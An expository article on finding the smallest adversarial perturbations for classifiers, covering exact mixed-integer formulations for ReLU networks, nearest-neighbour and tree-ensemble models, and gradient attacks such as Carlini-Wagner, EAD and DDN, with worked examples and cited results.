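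All of these theorems concern random weights. For trained networks, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank the same photographs to several resolutions and trained networks on each. At higher resolutions, attacks needed less distortion to reach a given success rate, and forcing a particular wrong answer took only slightly more. But they measure distortion as mean squared error, which is the squared L2 size divided by d, so it can fall as resolution rises even if the L2 size stays constant. For example, an L2 size of 0.5 is a mean squared error of 0.00008 at 3,072 features and 0.000005 at 49,152.

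Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also found that real image classes occupy a rapidly shrinking share of the space as resolution rises. This contradicts the assumption behind a rival explanation based on the geometry of the inputs, that each class is spread smoothly over a high-dimensional cube. If it were, most images would lie close to the edge of their class's region, whatever the classifier. Attacks still became easier as resolution rose, and the researchers leave the cause open.

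The number of features may be the wrong dimension to use. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) instead considers the dimension of the set of inputs that a network assigns to a class, meaning the number of independent directions the set extends in. In a toy model with 3,072 features, where the set is an ellipsoid, the L2 distance from a random point to the set is about 22 if the ellipsoid has few dimensions and about 7 if it has all 3,072. Both distances are far larger than real adversarial perturbations because the model starts from random points instead of photographs. The model therefore suggests that the smallest perturbation shrinks as the set's dimension grows, but it doesn't predict the perturbation's size.

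## Computing the exact minimum with linear and quadratic programs

A gradient predicts the size of the smallest perturbation well only if the margin's slope stays nearly constant up to the decision boundary. In a ReLU network, the slope changes only where some ReLU switches on or off. Between switches the network is exactly linear, so a linear or quadratic program can find the smallest perturbation for each combination of on and off states. The smallest of these results is the minimum for the whole network.

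### One linear region at a time

Once an attacker fixes which ReLUs are on and which are off, every score is a weighted sum of the features. The inputs that produce this pattern form a linear region. Its borders are also linear constraints, because the input to each ReLU must be at least zero if the ReLU is on and at most zero if it is off.

Finding the smallest perturbation in one region therefore means solving the same program as for a linear classifier (linear for L1 and L∞, quadratic for L2), with extra linear constraints.

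Take a network with two features, two ReLUs and the margin

> 1.1 − relu(δ₁ + 0.1) − relu(2δ₂ − 0.5)

At δ = 0, the first ReLU outputs 0.1, the second is off, and the margin is 1. The gradient is (−1, 0), because small changes to the second feature have no effect. The first-order estimate is therefore 1 under every norm. The network has four regions:

| ReLUs that are on | Needed for a margin of zero | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
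|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only (the starting region) | δ₁ ≥ 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | δ₁ + 2δ₂ ≥ 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.671 | 0.5 |
| Second only | δ₂ ≥ 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.806 | 0.8 |
| Neither | impossible | – | – | – |

The minimum lies in the region where both ReLUs are on. It is (0, 0.75) under L1, (0.3, 0.6) under L2 and (0.5, 0.5) under L∞. An attacker who followed the initial gradient would change only the first feature, but the L1 minimum changes only the second. The second feature has no effect at the start but becomes twice as effective as the first once it has risen by 0.25.

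Within a region, an L1 solution can change more features than the margin constraint alone would require, as the third row shows. The first ReLU is off only if δ₁ is at most −0.1, so the solution in that row is (−0.1, 0.8). The change to the first feature only keeps the perturbation inside the region.

A network of realistic size has too many regions to check them all. With 100 ReLUs there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) on/off patterns, although many of them cannot occur. Croce, Rauber and Hein (2019) therefore check only 400 or 500 regions per image in *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*. Their search starts from a point on the decision boundary, picks random points close to it, and solves the quadratic program for the region around each one. When it finds a smaller perturbation, it continues from there. It also stores the patterns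 it has already tried, so it never solves the program for the same region twice.

The search works because the decision boundary continues from one region into the next, so a region near a good solution often contains a better one. An earlier version could handle about 10,000 ReLUs. Croce and colleagues handled more than 2.8 million with a solver that runs on a graphics processor and doesn't need to store the full list of constraints. Each program gives the exact minimum for its region (up to the solver's accuracy), but the search as a whole gives only an upper bound, because a region it never visited may contain a smaller perturbation.

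### Replacing the regions with 0-or-1 variables

A mixed-integer program covers all the regions at once. Tjeng and colleagues give each ReLU a variable a, which is 1 if the ReLU is on and 0 if it is off. Let z be the ReLU's input and y its output, and suppose z always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The constraints are

> y ≥ z, y ≥ 0, y ≤ u × a, y ≤ z − l × (1 − a), and a is 0 or 1

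If a is 0, the third constraint makes y 0, and the first then requires z to be at most 0. If a is 1, the first and fourth constraints together make y equal to z, and the second requires z to be at least 0. In both cases, y is the correct ReLU output.

For the two-feature network, the margin constraint becomes y₁ + y₂ ≥ 1.1. The size objectives don't change, and all three norms use the same 0-or-1 variables, so the program is mixed-integer linear for L1 or L∞ and mixed-integer quadratic for L2.

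An untargeted attack also needs the highest score among the wrong classes. Tjeng and colleagues encode this maximum in a similar way, with one 0-or-1 variable per class, exactly one of which must be 1. They leave out any class that can't have the highest score.

Max-pooling layers, which output the largest of several values, can be encoded the same way. Average pooling, convolutions and the skip connections of residual networks are linear, so they need no new 0-or-1 variables.

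### How the solver rules out regions

The solver first lets every a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the mixed-integer program into an ordinary linear or quadratic one. Every feasible solution of the original program is also feasible in this relaxed one, so the relaxed minimum is a lower bound on the true minimum.

The usefulness of the bound depends on l and u. If each feature of the example can change by up to 1 in either direction, the first ReLU's input ranges from −0.9 to 1.1 and the second's from −2.5 to 1.5. With no perturbation, the real outputs are 0.1 and 0, but the relaxed constraints allow outputs of up to 0.55 and 0.75. The relaxed outputs can therefore add up to 1.3, more than the required 1.1. This makes δ = 0 feasible in the relaxed program, so it gives only the trivial lower bound of 0.

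Now suppose an attack has already found (0, 0.75). Any better L1 solution changes each feature by less than 0.75, which narrows the two ranges to −0.65 to 0.85 and −2 to 1. The lower bound rises to about 0.26. The solver then fixes one variable at a time:

- If the second ReLU is off, the first would have to supply 1.1 by itself but can supply at most 0.85. This rules out two regions at once.
- If the second ReLU is on, the lower bound is about 0.59, which is still below 0.75, so the solver has to fix the first ReLU too.
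- If both are on, the minimum is 0.75. If only the second is on, δ₂ has to be at least 0.8, which is outside the range.

No perturbation smaller than 0.75 exists, so the attack had already found the minimum. In a network with two ReLUs, this saves no work over checking the four regions, but in a larger network a single early step can rule out a very large number of regions.

The L∞ minimum is easier to compute here. If an attack has found (0.5, 0.5), the ranges shrink to −0.4 to 0.6 and −1.5 to 0.5, and the relaxed minimum is already 0.5, so the solver doesn't have to fix anything. Two separate feature ranges can represent an L∞ limit because both features can reach the ends of their ranges together. They can't represent an L1 limit of 0.75, since changing one feature by 0.75 means the other can't change at all.

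### What determines the solving time

Tjeng and colleagues found that the total number of ReLUs matters less than the number of unstable ones, which can't be identified as on or off in advance. A stable ReLU needs no 0-or-1 variable. The table gives averages per image for four networks that classify handwritten digits, with an L∞ limit of 0.1.

| Network | Training | ReLUs | Unstable | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
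| Small convolutional | for certificates, with linear programs | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional | on attacked inputs | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Large convolutional | for certificates, with linear programs | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| One hidden layer | for certificates, with semidefinite programs | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The network with 500 ReLUs took nearly seven times as long as the one with 48,064. The first two networks have identical architectures, but the second took almost 40 times as long as the first. It had more unstable ReLUs, and the solver could eliminate fewer wrong classes in advance (about three on average, compared with six or seven).

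Tighter ranges make more ReLUs stable but take longer to compute. Interval arithmetic computes a range quickly by assuming that all the inputs to a unit take their worst values together. Linear programming is slower but gives tighter ranges. Tjeng and colleagues start with interval arithmetic and use linear programming only for ReLUs whose range still includes zero. If interval arithmetic gives a range of 0.1 to 3, for example, the ReLU is always on, so there is no need to refine the range.

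They then removed their improvements one at a time on the small convolutional network that took 3.5 seconds per image. Using linear programming for every range took 7.8 seconds. Computing the ranges for all valid images, instead of only those within the L∞ limit, took 58 seconds, plus an hour of preparation. Replacing l and u with a symmetric range, such as −0.85 to 0.85 instead of −0.65 to 0.85, took 4,598 seconds.

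A minimum-norm problem has no L∞ limit to narrow the ranges until an attack finds a first perturbation, whereas a fixed-budget problem comes with one. Running a good attack first therefore helps the exact solver too.

Training can also make a network easier to solve. Tjeng and colleagues took the network with 500 ReLUs and set the smallest 80% of the weights in its first layer and the smallest 25% in its second to zero. Its error rate on ordinary digits rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, but the average solve time fell from 312 to 70 seconds, and the solver ran out of time on 3% of images instead of 16%.

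The 3.5 seconds are for Gurobi, a commercial solver. Two free solvers, Cbc and GLPK, took 19 and 36 seconds respectively and left more images unresolved.

### Exact results for neural networks

Tjeng and colleagues computed the exact size of the smallest adversarial perturbation for each of 100 digit images on networks with two or three hidden layers of 20 ReLUs each, and every run finished. Under the L∞ norm, their solver was 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex, an earlier exact method based on logical reasoning. The gap between the best certified lower bounds and the exact minimum was larger for the deeper network.

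On larger networks, they tested whether an adversarial example exists within a fixed L∞ limit. For four versions of the small convolutional network, each trained for a different limit, they answered this for all 10,000 test digits. The gradient attack missed adversarial examples for nearly 10% of the digits at a limit of 0.4, 3.1% at 0.3, 1.1% at 0.2 and 0.27% at 0.1. It mostly failed on digits whose smallest adversarial perturbation was just under the limit.

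Their largest network was a residual network for CIFAR-10 with 107,496 ReLUs. At an L∞ limit of 8/255, the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images, which placed the error rate under attack between 77.29% and 77.60%. But this network misclassifies 72.93% of ordinary test images. Its training made it easy to verify but much less accurate, so the result isn't evidence that exact solvers can handle an accurate network of the same size.

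The minimum L1 perturbation size for an ordinarily trained network is much harder to compute. In *Partition-Based Formulations for Mixed-Integer Optimization of Trained ReLU Neural Networks*, Tsay, Thebelt and colleagues (2021) looked for the smallest L1 perturbation that makes the second most likely digit score as high as the correct one. They gave Gurobi an hour per image and compared the standard encoding with a tighter one.

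The standard encoding uses a single range for the whole weighted sum that enters a ReLU. Tsay and colleagues split the sum into groups with similar weights and give each group its own range. More groups make the relaxed program tighter, so the solver rules out more combinations at each step, but they also make it larger, so each step takes longer. The encoding is equivalent to the standard one with one group and is the tightest possible for a single ReLU with one group per input. Two groups worked best for this problem.

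| Hidden layers | Solved, standard | Solved, two groups | Average time, standard | Average time, two groups | Average L1 minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 50 | 52 | 93 | 675 s | 151 s | 6.51 |
| 2 × 75 | 16 | 37 | 547 s | 311 s | 4.41 |
| 2 × 100 | 7 | 13 | 711 s | 573 s | 2.73 |

The averages in the last column cover only the images that every encoding solved, which on the widest network was at most seven. Problems with small minima are usually easier to solve, so these images are probably unrepresentative. The falling averages therefore don't show that wider networks are more fragile.

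Tsay and colleagues also illustrate the usual contrast between sparse L1 and spread-out L∞ solutions, using a 9 that their smallest network misclassifies as a 4.

Fischetti and Jo's *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs* (2017) was an early use of this kind of program to construct adversarial examples. It reports solving the programs for small networks to proven optimality within seconds on an ordinary laptop. The same program can't train a network, because the weights would also be variables and the constraints would contain products of variables. *Feed-Forward Neural Networks as a Mixed-Integer Program* (2024) reuses Fischetti and Jo's set-up, which takes a correctly classified digit and adds linear inequalities that force the network to give a wrong answer.

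These programs can include a limit on each pixel's change, since this adds only linear constraints. In the two-feature network, a limit of 0.6 per feature moves the L1 solution from (0, 0.75) to (0.3, 0.6), which has an L1 size of 0.9. The L2 solution was already (0.3, 0.6), so the limit affects L1 more than L2, as it did for the linear classifier.

### Nearest-neighbour classifiers

For some classifiers, the exact minimum can be computed without 0-or-1 variables. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training examples and gives each new input the label of the closest one, usually by L2 distance. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019) were the first to compute exact minimal perturbations for nearest-neighbour classifiers, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers*.

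To change the label, an attacker has to move the input closer to some training example of another class than to every example of the correct class. Each comparison of squared distances gives a linear constraint, because the squares of the changes δᵢ appear on both sides and cancel.

Suppose the input is (0, 0), the nearest correct example is (2, 0), and an example of another class is (1, 2). The input is at a distance of 2 from the correct example and about 2.24 from the other. The constraint is

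> −δ₁ + 2δ₂ ≥ 0.5

The smallest perturbation is (0, 0.25) under L1, (−0.1, 0.2) under L2, and about (−0.17, 0.17) under L∞. As with a linear region, finding it is a linear program for L1 and L∞ and a quadratic program for L2. The classifier compares L2 distances whichever norm we use to measure the perturbation, so the constraint is linear in all three cases.

In this example, the smallest L2 perturbation has size 0.22, but moving towards (1, 2) takes an L2 distance of 0.37. The example contradicts an earlier paper's claim that the smallest L2 perturbation always points straight at a training example of another class. Wang and colleagues show that the ratio of the two distances can be arbitrarily large.

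There is one program for each training example of another class, or about 54,000 for a handwritten digit. Wang and colleagues skip nearly all of them. The input has to cross the plane halfway between the two examples in each comparison, so its distance to that plane is a lower bound on the perturbation's size that is quick to compute. If the bound exceeds the size of the smallest perturbation found so far, they skip the program. They solved an average of 2.5 programs per digit.

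On 100 digits, the exact minimum L2 perturbation averaged 1.491. Moving towards a nearby example of another class gave an average of 1.851, and attacking a smooth imitation of the classifier gave 1.616. The exact calculation took 178 seconds for all 100 digits, only slightly longer than the 164 seconds for the smooth-imitation attack.

Each of these programs also has a dual, a maximisation problem in which every feasible solution gives a lower bound on the minimum. An attacker who stops the minimisation early therefore still has a valid upper bound, and a defender who stops early on the dual problems has a certified lower bound. If both continue to the end, the two bounds are equal.

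The number of programs grows quickly if the classifier takes a vote among several neighbours, because each combination of neighbours needs its own program. Wang and colleagues computed only bounds for this case. On a classifier that distinguishes 0s from 8s, the average minimum lies between 2.27 and 2.49 with one neighbour, and between 2.18 and 3.79 with nine.

### Tree ensembles

A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether a pixel is darker than 0.5, until it reaches a leaf that holds a number. An ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees, and the sign of the total determines which of two classes it predicts. Gradient attacks don't work on these ensembles because the score is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the thresholds. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, find the smallest perturbation with a mixed-integer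 program that has a 0-or-1 variable for each test and further variables that select one leaf in each tree.

In contrast to neural networks, the program stays linear under L2. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.3 and the trees compare it only with 0.5 and 0.8. These thresholds divide the pixel's range into three intervals, and the trees' output depends only on which interval the pixel is in. The best way to reach an interval is to stop at its nearest edge. The size of each possible move is therefore a constant that one can compute in advance:

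| New interval | L0 | L1 | Squared L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Above 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Let p be 1 if the pixel is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and let q be 1 if it is below 0.8 and 0 otherwise. The L1 size is 0.2(1 − p) + 0.3(1 − q), and the squared L2 size is 0.04(1 − p) + 0.21(1 − q). Both are linear in p and q. Changing the norm changes only the coefficients, even for L0, except that L∞ needs one extra variable for the largest change.

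The pixel has to end up strictly on one side of each threshold, which an ordinary linear constraint can't express. Kantchelian and colleagues therefore move it 0.0001 past the threshold where necessary. The same difficulty arises when an attack must leave some classifiers correct. Belavadi and colleagues' programs, for example, require those classifiers to keep a strictly positive margin. In such cases the computed minimum is exact only up to a small tolerance.

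The problem is hard even though it is linear. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that even deciding whether any input gets a positive score is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. In practice, the solver found exact minima for an ensemble of 1,000 trees with up to four questions on each path. After they retrained this model to resist attacks, the solver had not finished after a day.

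### When the ranking of models depends on the norm

Kantchelian and colleagues compared seven models for classifying handwritten digits as 2 or 6, using 100 images that all seven classified correctly. The two tree ensembles had error rates of only 0.20% and 0.25% but were the most fragile of the seven under every norm, so high accuracy doesn't guarantee a large minimal perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed adversarial examples to the linearity of neural networks, but these results show that models with no linear slope can be even more fragile.

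Kantchelian and colleagues tried to make the boosted trees, one of the two ensembles, more robust. In each round of training, they added copies of the training images in which an attack had changed up to 28 pixels by any amount, which is an L0 limit. The retrained model appeared to be the most robust of all under L0, but it was considerably more fragile than the original under L1, L2 and L∞.

The evidence for the harm is stronger than the evidence for the benefit. The solver couldn't finish on the retrained model, so the perturbation sizes for that model are upper bounds from an hour's search, while those for the original trees are exact. Under L1, L2 and L∞, the retrained model's upper bounds are below the original's exact minima, which proves that robustness fell. Under L0, the retrained model has a larger upper bound than the runner-up, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel.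 The runner-up's sizes are also upper bounds, so either model could have the larger true minimum.

Wang and colleagues compared a nearest-neighbour classifier with a convolutional network on handwritten digits, under an L∞ limit of 0.1. The network made fewer errors on ordinary digits (1.07% against 3.41%), but an attack raised its error rate to 81.68%, while the nearest-neighbour classifier's exact error rate under attack was 27.06%. The nearest-neighbour classifier's advantage holds only over ordinary training, since a robustly trained network that Tjeng and colleagues tested at the same limit had an exact error rate of 4.38%. Wang and colleagues note that nearest-neighbour classifiers are too inaccurate on more complex images such as those in CIFAR-10.

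### How far exact methods reach

These are the largest cases from the studies above, by norm.

| Model | Norm | Largest case | What the solver establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU network, robustly trained | L∞ | 107,496 ReLUs | Whether an attack within a fixed limit exists, for all but 0.31% of images |
| ReLU network, ordinary training | L1 | 200 ReLUs | The minimum size, for a few images within an hour each |
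| ReLU network | L2 | 2.8 million ReLUs | An upper bound only, from a search of a few hundred regions |
| Nearest neighbour | L2 | Full set of training digits | The minimum size, in about two seconds per image |
| Tree ensemble | L0, L1, L2, L∞ | 1,000 trees | The minimum size |

The results date from 2015 to 2021, so they are a lower bound on what exact solvers can do in 2026. The gap between 107,496 and 200 ReLUs doesn't measure how much harder L1 is than L∞, because the rows also differ in the solver's task and the network's training. A solver that tests a fixed limit on perturbation size can stop once it has established whether an attack exists, whereas one that finds the minimum has to rule out every smaller perturbation. Robust training makes more ReLUs stable, which makes the problem easier to solve.

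The quadratic objective adds less difficulty than one might expect. Computing the exact minimum for a neural network requires the same 0-or-1 variables under every norm, and these variables make the solving time grow exponentially in the worst case. L2 makes each relaxed program quadratic, but it avoids the thousands of extra constraints that L1 and L∞ need for an image.

The solver can affect running time more than the type of program does. Wang and colleagues report that a commercial solver took 20 seconds for one of their quadratic programs with 6,000 training examples. Their own method takes advantage of how few constraints affect the solution (about 50 out of 7,600 on average), and it handled all the programs for an input in three seconds.

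L2 has a clearer disadvantage in the fixed-budget problem. A limit on the L1 or L∞ size is a set of linear constraints, so a mixed-integer linear solver can handle it directly. A limit on the L2 size is a quadratic constraint, which the linear encoding of Tjeng and colleagues doesn't cover. One can still get an exact L2 answer by minimising the squared size and comparing the result with the limit, but that requires solving the harder minimum-norm problem.

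## Running an approximate attack on a large network

Exact solvers have difficulty with ordinary networks of 200 ReLUs, and a large image network has millions. Attackers and testers of large networks use gradients instead. They keep the network's weights fixed and change the input in many small steps, trying to cause an error while staying close to the original input. The size of any perturbation that succeeds is an upper bound on the true minimum, but how close it comes depends heavily on the algorithm and its settings.

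### From a constraint to a penalty

Gradient methods can't use the condition "the classifier gives the wrong answer" directly, because it is either true or false and has no slope. Penalty methods replace it with a loss that falls as the classifier gets closer to an error:

> minimise (size of δ) + c × loss(x + δ), subject to 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1

The constant c sets how much larger a perturbation the attacker accepts in return for a lower loss. If c is too small, the objective is lowest when the input is nearly unchanged, and the attack fails.

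Szegedy and colleagues already used a penalty in 2013, with cross-entropy as the loss and an optimiser that accepts box constraints. They put the weight c on the perturbation's size rather than on the loss, so a large c favours small perturbations. They say to search for the smallest c that produces the target class, but it should be the largest, since a c near zero barely limits the perturbation. The method would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex, they note, but is only approximate for neural networks.

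The four-feature linear classifier, with weights (4, 2, 2, 1) and a margin of 2, shows how c works. Let the loss equal the margin while the margin is positive, and zero otherwise. With the squared L2 norm as the size, c = 0.08 gives the perturbation (−0.16, −0.08, −0.08, −0.04), which lowers the margin only to 1. At c = 0.16 the perturbation reaches the boundary, and it stays there for larger c. With the L1 norm, the perturbation stays at zero until c reaches 0.25. Just above that value, it jumps straight to the boundary, at (−0.5, 0, 0, 0).

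Under L1, the size and the penalty both change at constant rates as the first feature moves, so either all of the movement is worthwhile or none of it is. Under the squared L2 norm, the first tiny movement adds almost nothing to the size, so some movement is worthwhile at any positive c. (The plain L2 norm jumps too, at c = 0.2, so the gradual growth comes from the squaring.)

### The choice of loss changes the perturbation

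Carlini and Wagner replaced cross-entropy with a loss based on the raw scores. For a targeted attack, it is

> max(highest other score − target's score, 0)

If the network gives a picture scores of 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for fox, and the attacker wants "fox", the loss is 4. It reaches zero when fox ties for the highest score. For an untargeted attack, the loss is the margin, or zero if the margin is negative.

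They compared seven losses on handwritten digits, each time targeting a random wrong class. These are the results for five of them, all using the same optimiser and treatment of the box constraint.

| Loss | Average L2 size of successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in raw scores, cut off at zero | 3.47 | 100% |
| Smoothed version of the same gap | 3.53 | 100% |
| Cross-entropy | 4.35 | 100% |
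| How far the target's probability is below 0.5 | 4.03 | 55% |
| Gap in probabilities, cut off at zero | 3.22 | 44% |

The 3.22 in the last row is misleading because the average leaves out the 56% of attacks that failed, which were probably the harder ones. Among the losses whose attacks always succeeded, cross-entropy gave perturbations about 25% larger than the gap in raw scores did. The network and images were the same, so this difference comes entirely from how well the attack searched.

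Carlini and Wagner call cross-entropy the worst of the seven losses. This doesn't match the table, where losses on probabilities fail about half the time. The remark better fits an early draft of their paper, which tested untargeted attacks. In that draft, the average perturbation size was 2.03 with cross-entropy and 1.11 with the gap in raw scores.

Their explanation starts from how the scores change along the straight line from the image to an adversarial example. The target's raw score rises almost linearly, but its probability stays near zero for most of the way and then rises sharply. With two classes and a margin of 10, the target's probability is about 0.000045, and it rises at a rate of 0.000045 per unit decrease in the margin. At the decision boundary, the rate is 0.25, more than 5,000 times as high. A c large enough to make the first step worthwhile is therefore thousands of times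 too large near the boundary, where the size of the perturbation then has almost no effect on the attack. For the loss in the fourth row, Carlini and Wagner needed an average c of a million.

They apply the same explanation to cross-entropy, but it holds only for untargeted attacks. An untargeted attack raises the cross-entropy of the correct class, which is almost flat when the classifier is confident. A targeted attack lowers the cross-entropy of the target class, which is steep at the start. *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues, 2020) derives the gradient for the targeted case. While the classifier is confident in its original answer, the gradient is at full strength, lowering that class's score and raising the target's. It fades to zero only once the classifier is confident in the target, and an attack seeking a minimal perturbation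 stops long before then.

Another drawback of targeted cross-entropy is that it keeps falling after the decision has changed. On the four-feature classifier with the squared L2 norm, the best perturbation lands exactly on the boundary only at c = 0.32. At c = 10, its L2 size is about 1.03 instead of 0.4, because the further reduction in loss outweighs the extra distance. The loss that stops at zero gives 0.4 at both values of c.

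Ozbulak and colleagues compared attacks on ImageNet photographs, holding the total perturbation equal. The raw-score loss, which has a reputation for being slow, did not need many more iterations than the alternatives. The iterative version of the fast gradient sign method, which people usually choose for its speed, needed the most.

### Searching for c

With the raw-score loss, any c above a threshold gives the same answer in principle. But a large c makes the first steps of gradient descent go wherever the loss falls fastest, so the attack may reach the decision boundary at a point farther away than necessary. Carlini and Wagner found that attacks on digits rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while attacks with c above 1 always succeeded but gave larger perturbations.

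They therefore recommend the smallest c that succeeds, which they find by a form of binary search. The resulting perturbation was within 5% of the size found with the best c for 70% of images, and within 30% for 98%. The best c is the best of those they tried, so these percentages don't measure the distance from the true minimum.

The search takes a lot of computation because each c needs its own run. To compare losses, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 gradient computations per image. A single c would not suit every image either. Rony and colleagues ran the attack on digits and found that the best c ranged from 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to 2⁵ (32), and that networks trained on attacked images often needed higher values.

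### Keeping the pixels valid

The simplest way to enforce the box constraint is to clip every pixel to between 0 and 1 after each step. This can disrupt optimisers with momentum, which base each step partly on previous ones without accounting for how clipping changed the image.

A second option is to leave the pixel values unclipped and clip the image only when computing the loss. If a pixel has drifted to 1.3, the network receives 1, and small changes to the pixel don't affect the loss. The slope for that pixel is therefore zero, which gives the optimiser no indication that lowering it well below 1 would help.

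Carlini and Wagner also tried replacing each pixel with a new variable vᵢ:

> xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(vᵢ) + 1)

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so the pixel stays between 0 and 1 whatever v is, and any ordinary optimiser will work. But the same small step in v moves a pixel at 0.5 about 13 times as far as a pixel at 0.98. A fully white or black pixel would need an infinite v, so their program stretches the formula slightly.

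With the raw-score loss, the average perturbation size was 3.41 with clipping after each step, 3.47 with the tanh variables, and 4.11 with clipping inside the loss. The tanh variables were convenient but didn't make the perturbations smaller than clipping after each step did. For L1, they also interfere with a more useful operation.

### Adding L1 to the objective

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, extended this L2 attack with an L1 term:

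> minimise c × loss(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², subject to the box constraint

The elastic-net attack (EAD) penalises both the sum of absolute changes (L1) and the sum of squared changes. It is named after elastic-net regression, which combines the same two penalties. The parameter β sets the weight on the L1 term. With β = 0, the objective is Carlini and Wagner's L2 objective. A larger β gives L1 more weight, but the quadratic term remains, so EAD doesn't minimise L1 alone at any β.

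The slope of the L1 term jumps from −1 to 1 at zero, so ordinary gradient steps push a change that should be zero back and forth past zero and rarely land exactly on it. EAD therefore takes a gradient step using only the smooth parts of the objective (the loss and the squared L2 norm), then handles the L1 term by soft thresholding. This moves every change towards zero by a fixed amount and sets any change smaller than that amount to exactly zero. Finally, EAD clips the pixels to the valid range.

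Suppose the changes to three pixels after a gradient step are (0.30, 0.04, −0.02). Soft thresholding at 0.05 gives (0.25, 0, 0). A comparable step for a quadratic penalty divides every change by the same number, and dividing by 1.25 gives (0.24, 0.032, −0.016). The large change is nearly the same in both results, but the quadratic step leaves all three pixels altered.

Both results follow from small minimisation problems. If z is a change before the step and t the change after it, thresholding picks the t that minimises ½(t − z)² + 0.05|t|, and the quadratic step picks the t that minimises ½(t − z)² + ½ × 0.25t². The L1 penalty has a slope of 0.05 however small t is. For z = 0.04, moving t away from zero would reduce the first term at a rate of at most 0.04, which is less than 0.05, so t stays at zero. The quadratic penalty has a slope of 0.25t, which vanishes as t approaches zero. Moving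 t slightly from zero towards a nonzero z therefore always lowers the total, so no amount of quadratic shrinkage produces an exact zero.

Chen and colleagues attacked 1,000 digit images using different values of β, with a random wrong class as the target for each image. They also minimised the same objective with the tanh variables and an ordinary optimiser. Nearly every attack succeeded.

| β | L1, EAD | L2, EAD | L∞, EAD | L1, tanh variables | L2, tanh variables |
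|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.63 | 1.953 | 0.512 | 22.46 | 1.972 |
| 0.0001 | 20.98 | 1.951 | 0.521 | 23.11 | 2.013 |
| 0.001 | 17.40 | 2.001 | 0.594 | 22.42 | 1.977 |
| 0.01 | 13.56 | 2.395 | 0.852 | 22.27 | 2.026 |

When β rises from 0 to 0.01, the average L1 size of EAD's perturbations falls by 40% and their average L2 size rises by 23%. The effective support, computed from these averages, drops from about 134 pixels to about 32. At β = 0.001, the L1 size is already 23% lower than at β = 0, while the L2 size is only 2% higher.

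With the tanh variables, β makes almost no difference. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the kink in the L1 term, which the optimiser handles inefficiently. That probably explains part of it, but β also means different things in the two methods. The standard thresholding algorithm sets the threshold to β times the step size, whereas EAD's published algorithm uses β itself. At EAD's initial step size of 0.01, the L1 term therefore has an effective weight of 100β, which grows as the steps get shorter.

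The table supports this. At β = 0.01, EAD's stated objective for a successful attack is 0.01 times the L1 size plus the squared L2 size. Using the averages, the perturbations in EAD's last row score about 5.9, those in its first row, which it found without any L1 term, score about 4.0, and those in the tanh method's last row score about 4.3. So the tanh method did reasonably well on the stated objective, which hardly rewards sparsity at such a small β. EAD was solving a problem with a much heavier L1 term, and the comparison doesn't show how the tanh variables would do with an equally heavy one. Anyone who copies a β from one program to another should check which convention each uses.

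EAD also has to choose which of the many successful perturbations it finds to return. One rule, used for the figures above, picks the perturbation with the smallest β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂². Another picks the one with the smallest L1 size. At β = 0.001, switching to the L1 rule reduces the average L1 size from 17.40 to 14.11 and raises the L2 size from 2.001 to 2.211, without changing the search.

EAD can reach an even smaller L1 size. With the L1 rule and β = 0.05, the average was 11.59, so the usual setting of β = 0.001 overstates the minimum by at least 22%. Raising β doesn't always help, though. On CIFAR-10, the average L1 size fell to 5.15 at β = 0.005 and then rose to 6.57 at β = 0.05. With a threshold of 0.05, a pixel has to move by more than that in a single step to leave its original value, which excludes many small but useful changes.

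### Projecting instead of penalising

Other attacks don't use c. DeepFool repeatedly applies its exact solution for linear classifiers. It treats the network as linear around the current point, moves to the nearest boundary of that linear model, and checks whether the network's decision has changed. If it hasn't, DeepFool builds a new linear model at the new point and repeats, often needing only a few steps.

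DeepFool minimizes the length of each step from the current point, not the total distance from the original input. The path may change direction over several steps, so the total perturbation can be much longer than necessary. DeepFool also stops at the first success, without shortening the perturbation it found.

The attack of Rony and colleagues, decoupled direction and norm (DDN), keeps going after a success. It starts with a budget of 1 and repeats these steps:

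1. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy at the current point and rescale it to a fixed length.
2. Add it to δ.
3. If the current point already fools the network, reduce the budget by a small percentage. Otherwise, raise it by the same percentage.
4. Rescale δ so that its L2 size equals the new budget, then clip the pixels.

DDN returns the smallest perturbation that fooled the network. The gradient affects only the direction of δ, and whether the size goes up or down depends only on the network's answer. Cross-entropy therefore causes much less trouble here than in a penalty. Its slope may grow by several orders of magnitude during the attack, but rescaling removes that effect.

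If the percentage is 5%, a success followed by a failure multiplies the budget by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975. When the attack hovers around the decision boundary, the budget therefore shrinks by a quarter of a percent every two steps, which gives a fine search without a separate phase. The starting budget matters in a short run because getting from 1 down to 0.1 takes 45 successes in a row, nearly half of a run of 100 steps.

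Rony and colleagues report that their attack, DDN, finds perturbations comparable in size to those found by Carlini and Wagner's attack, with about a hundredth of the iterations. For 1,000 ImageNet photographs, DDN took less than 10 minutes, while Carlini and Wagner's attack took more than 35 hours.

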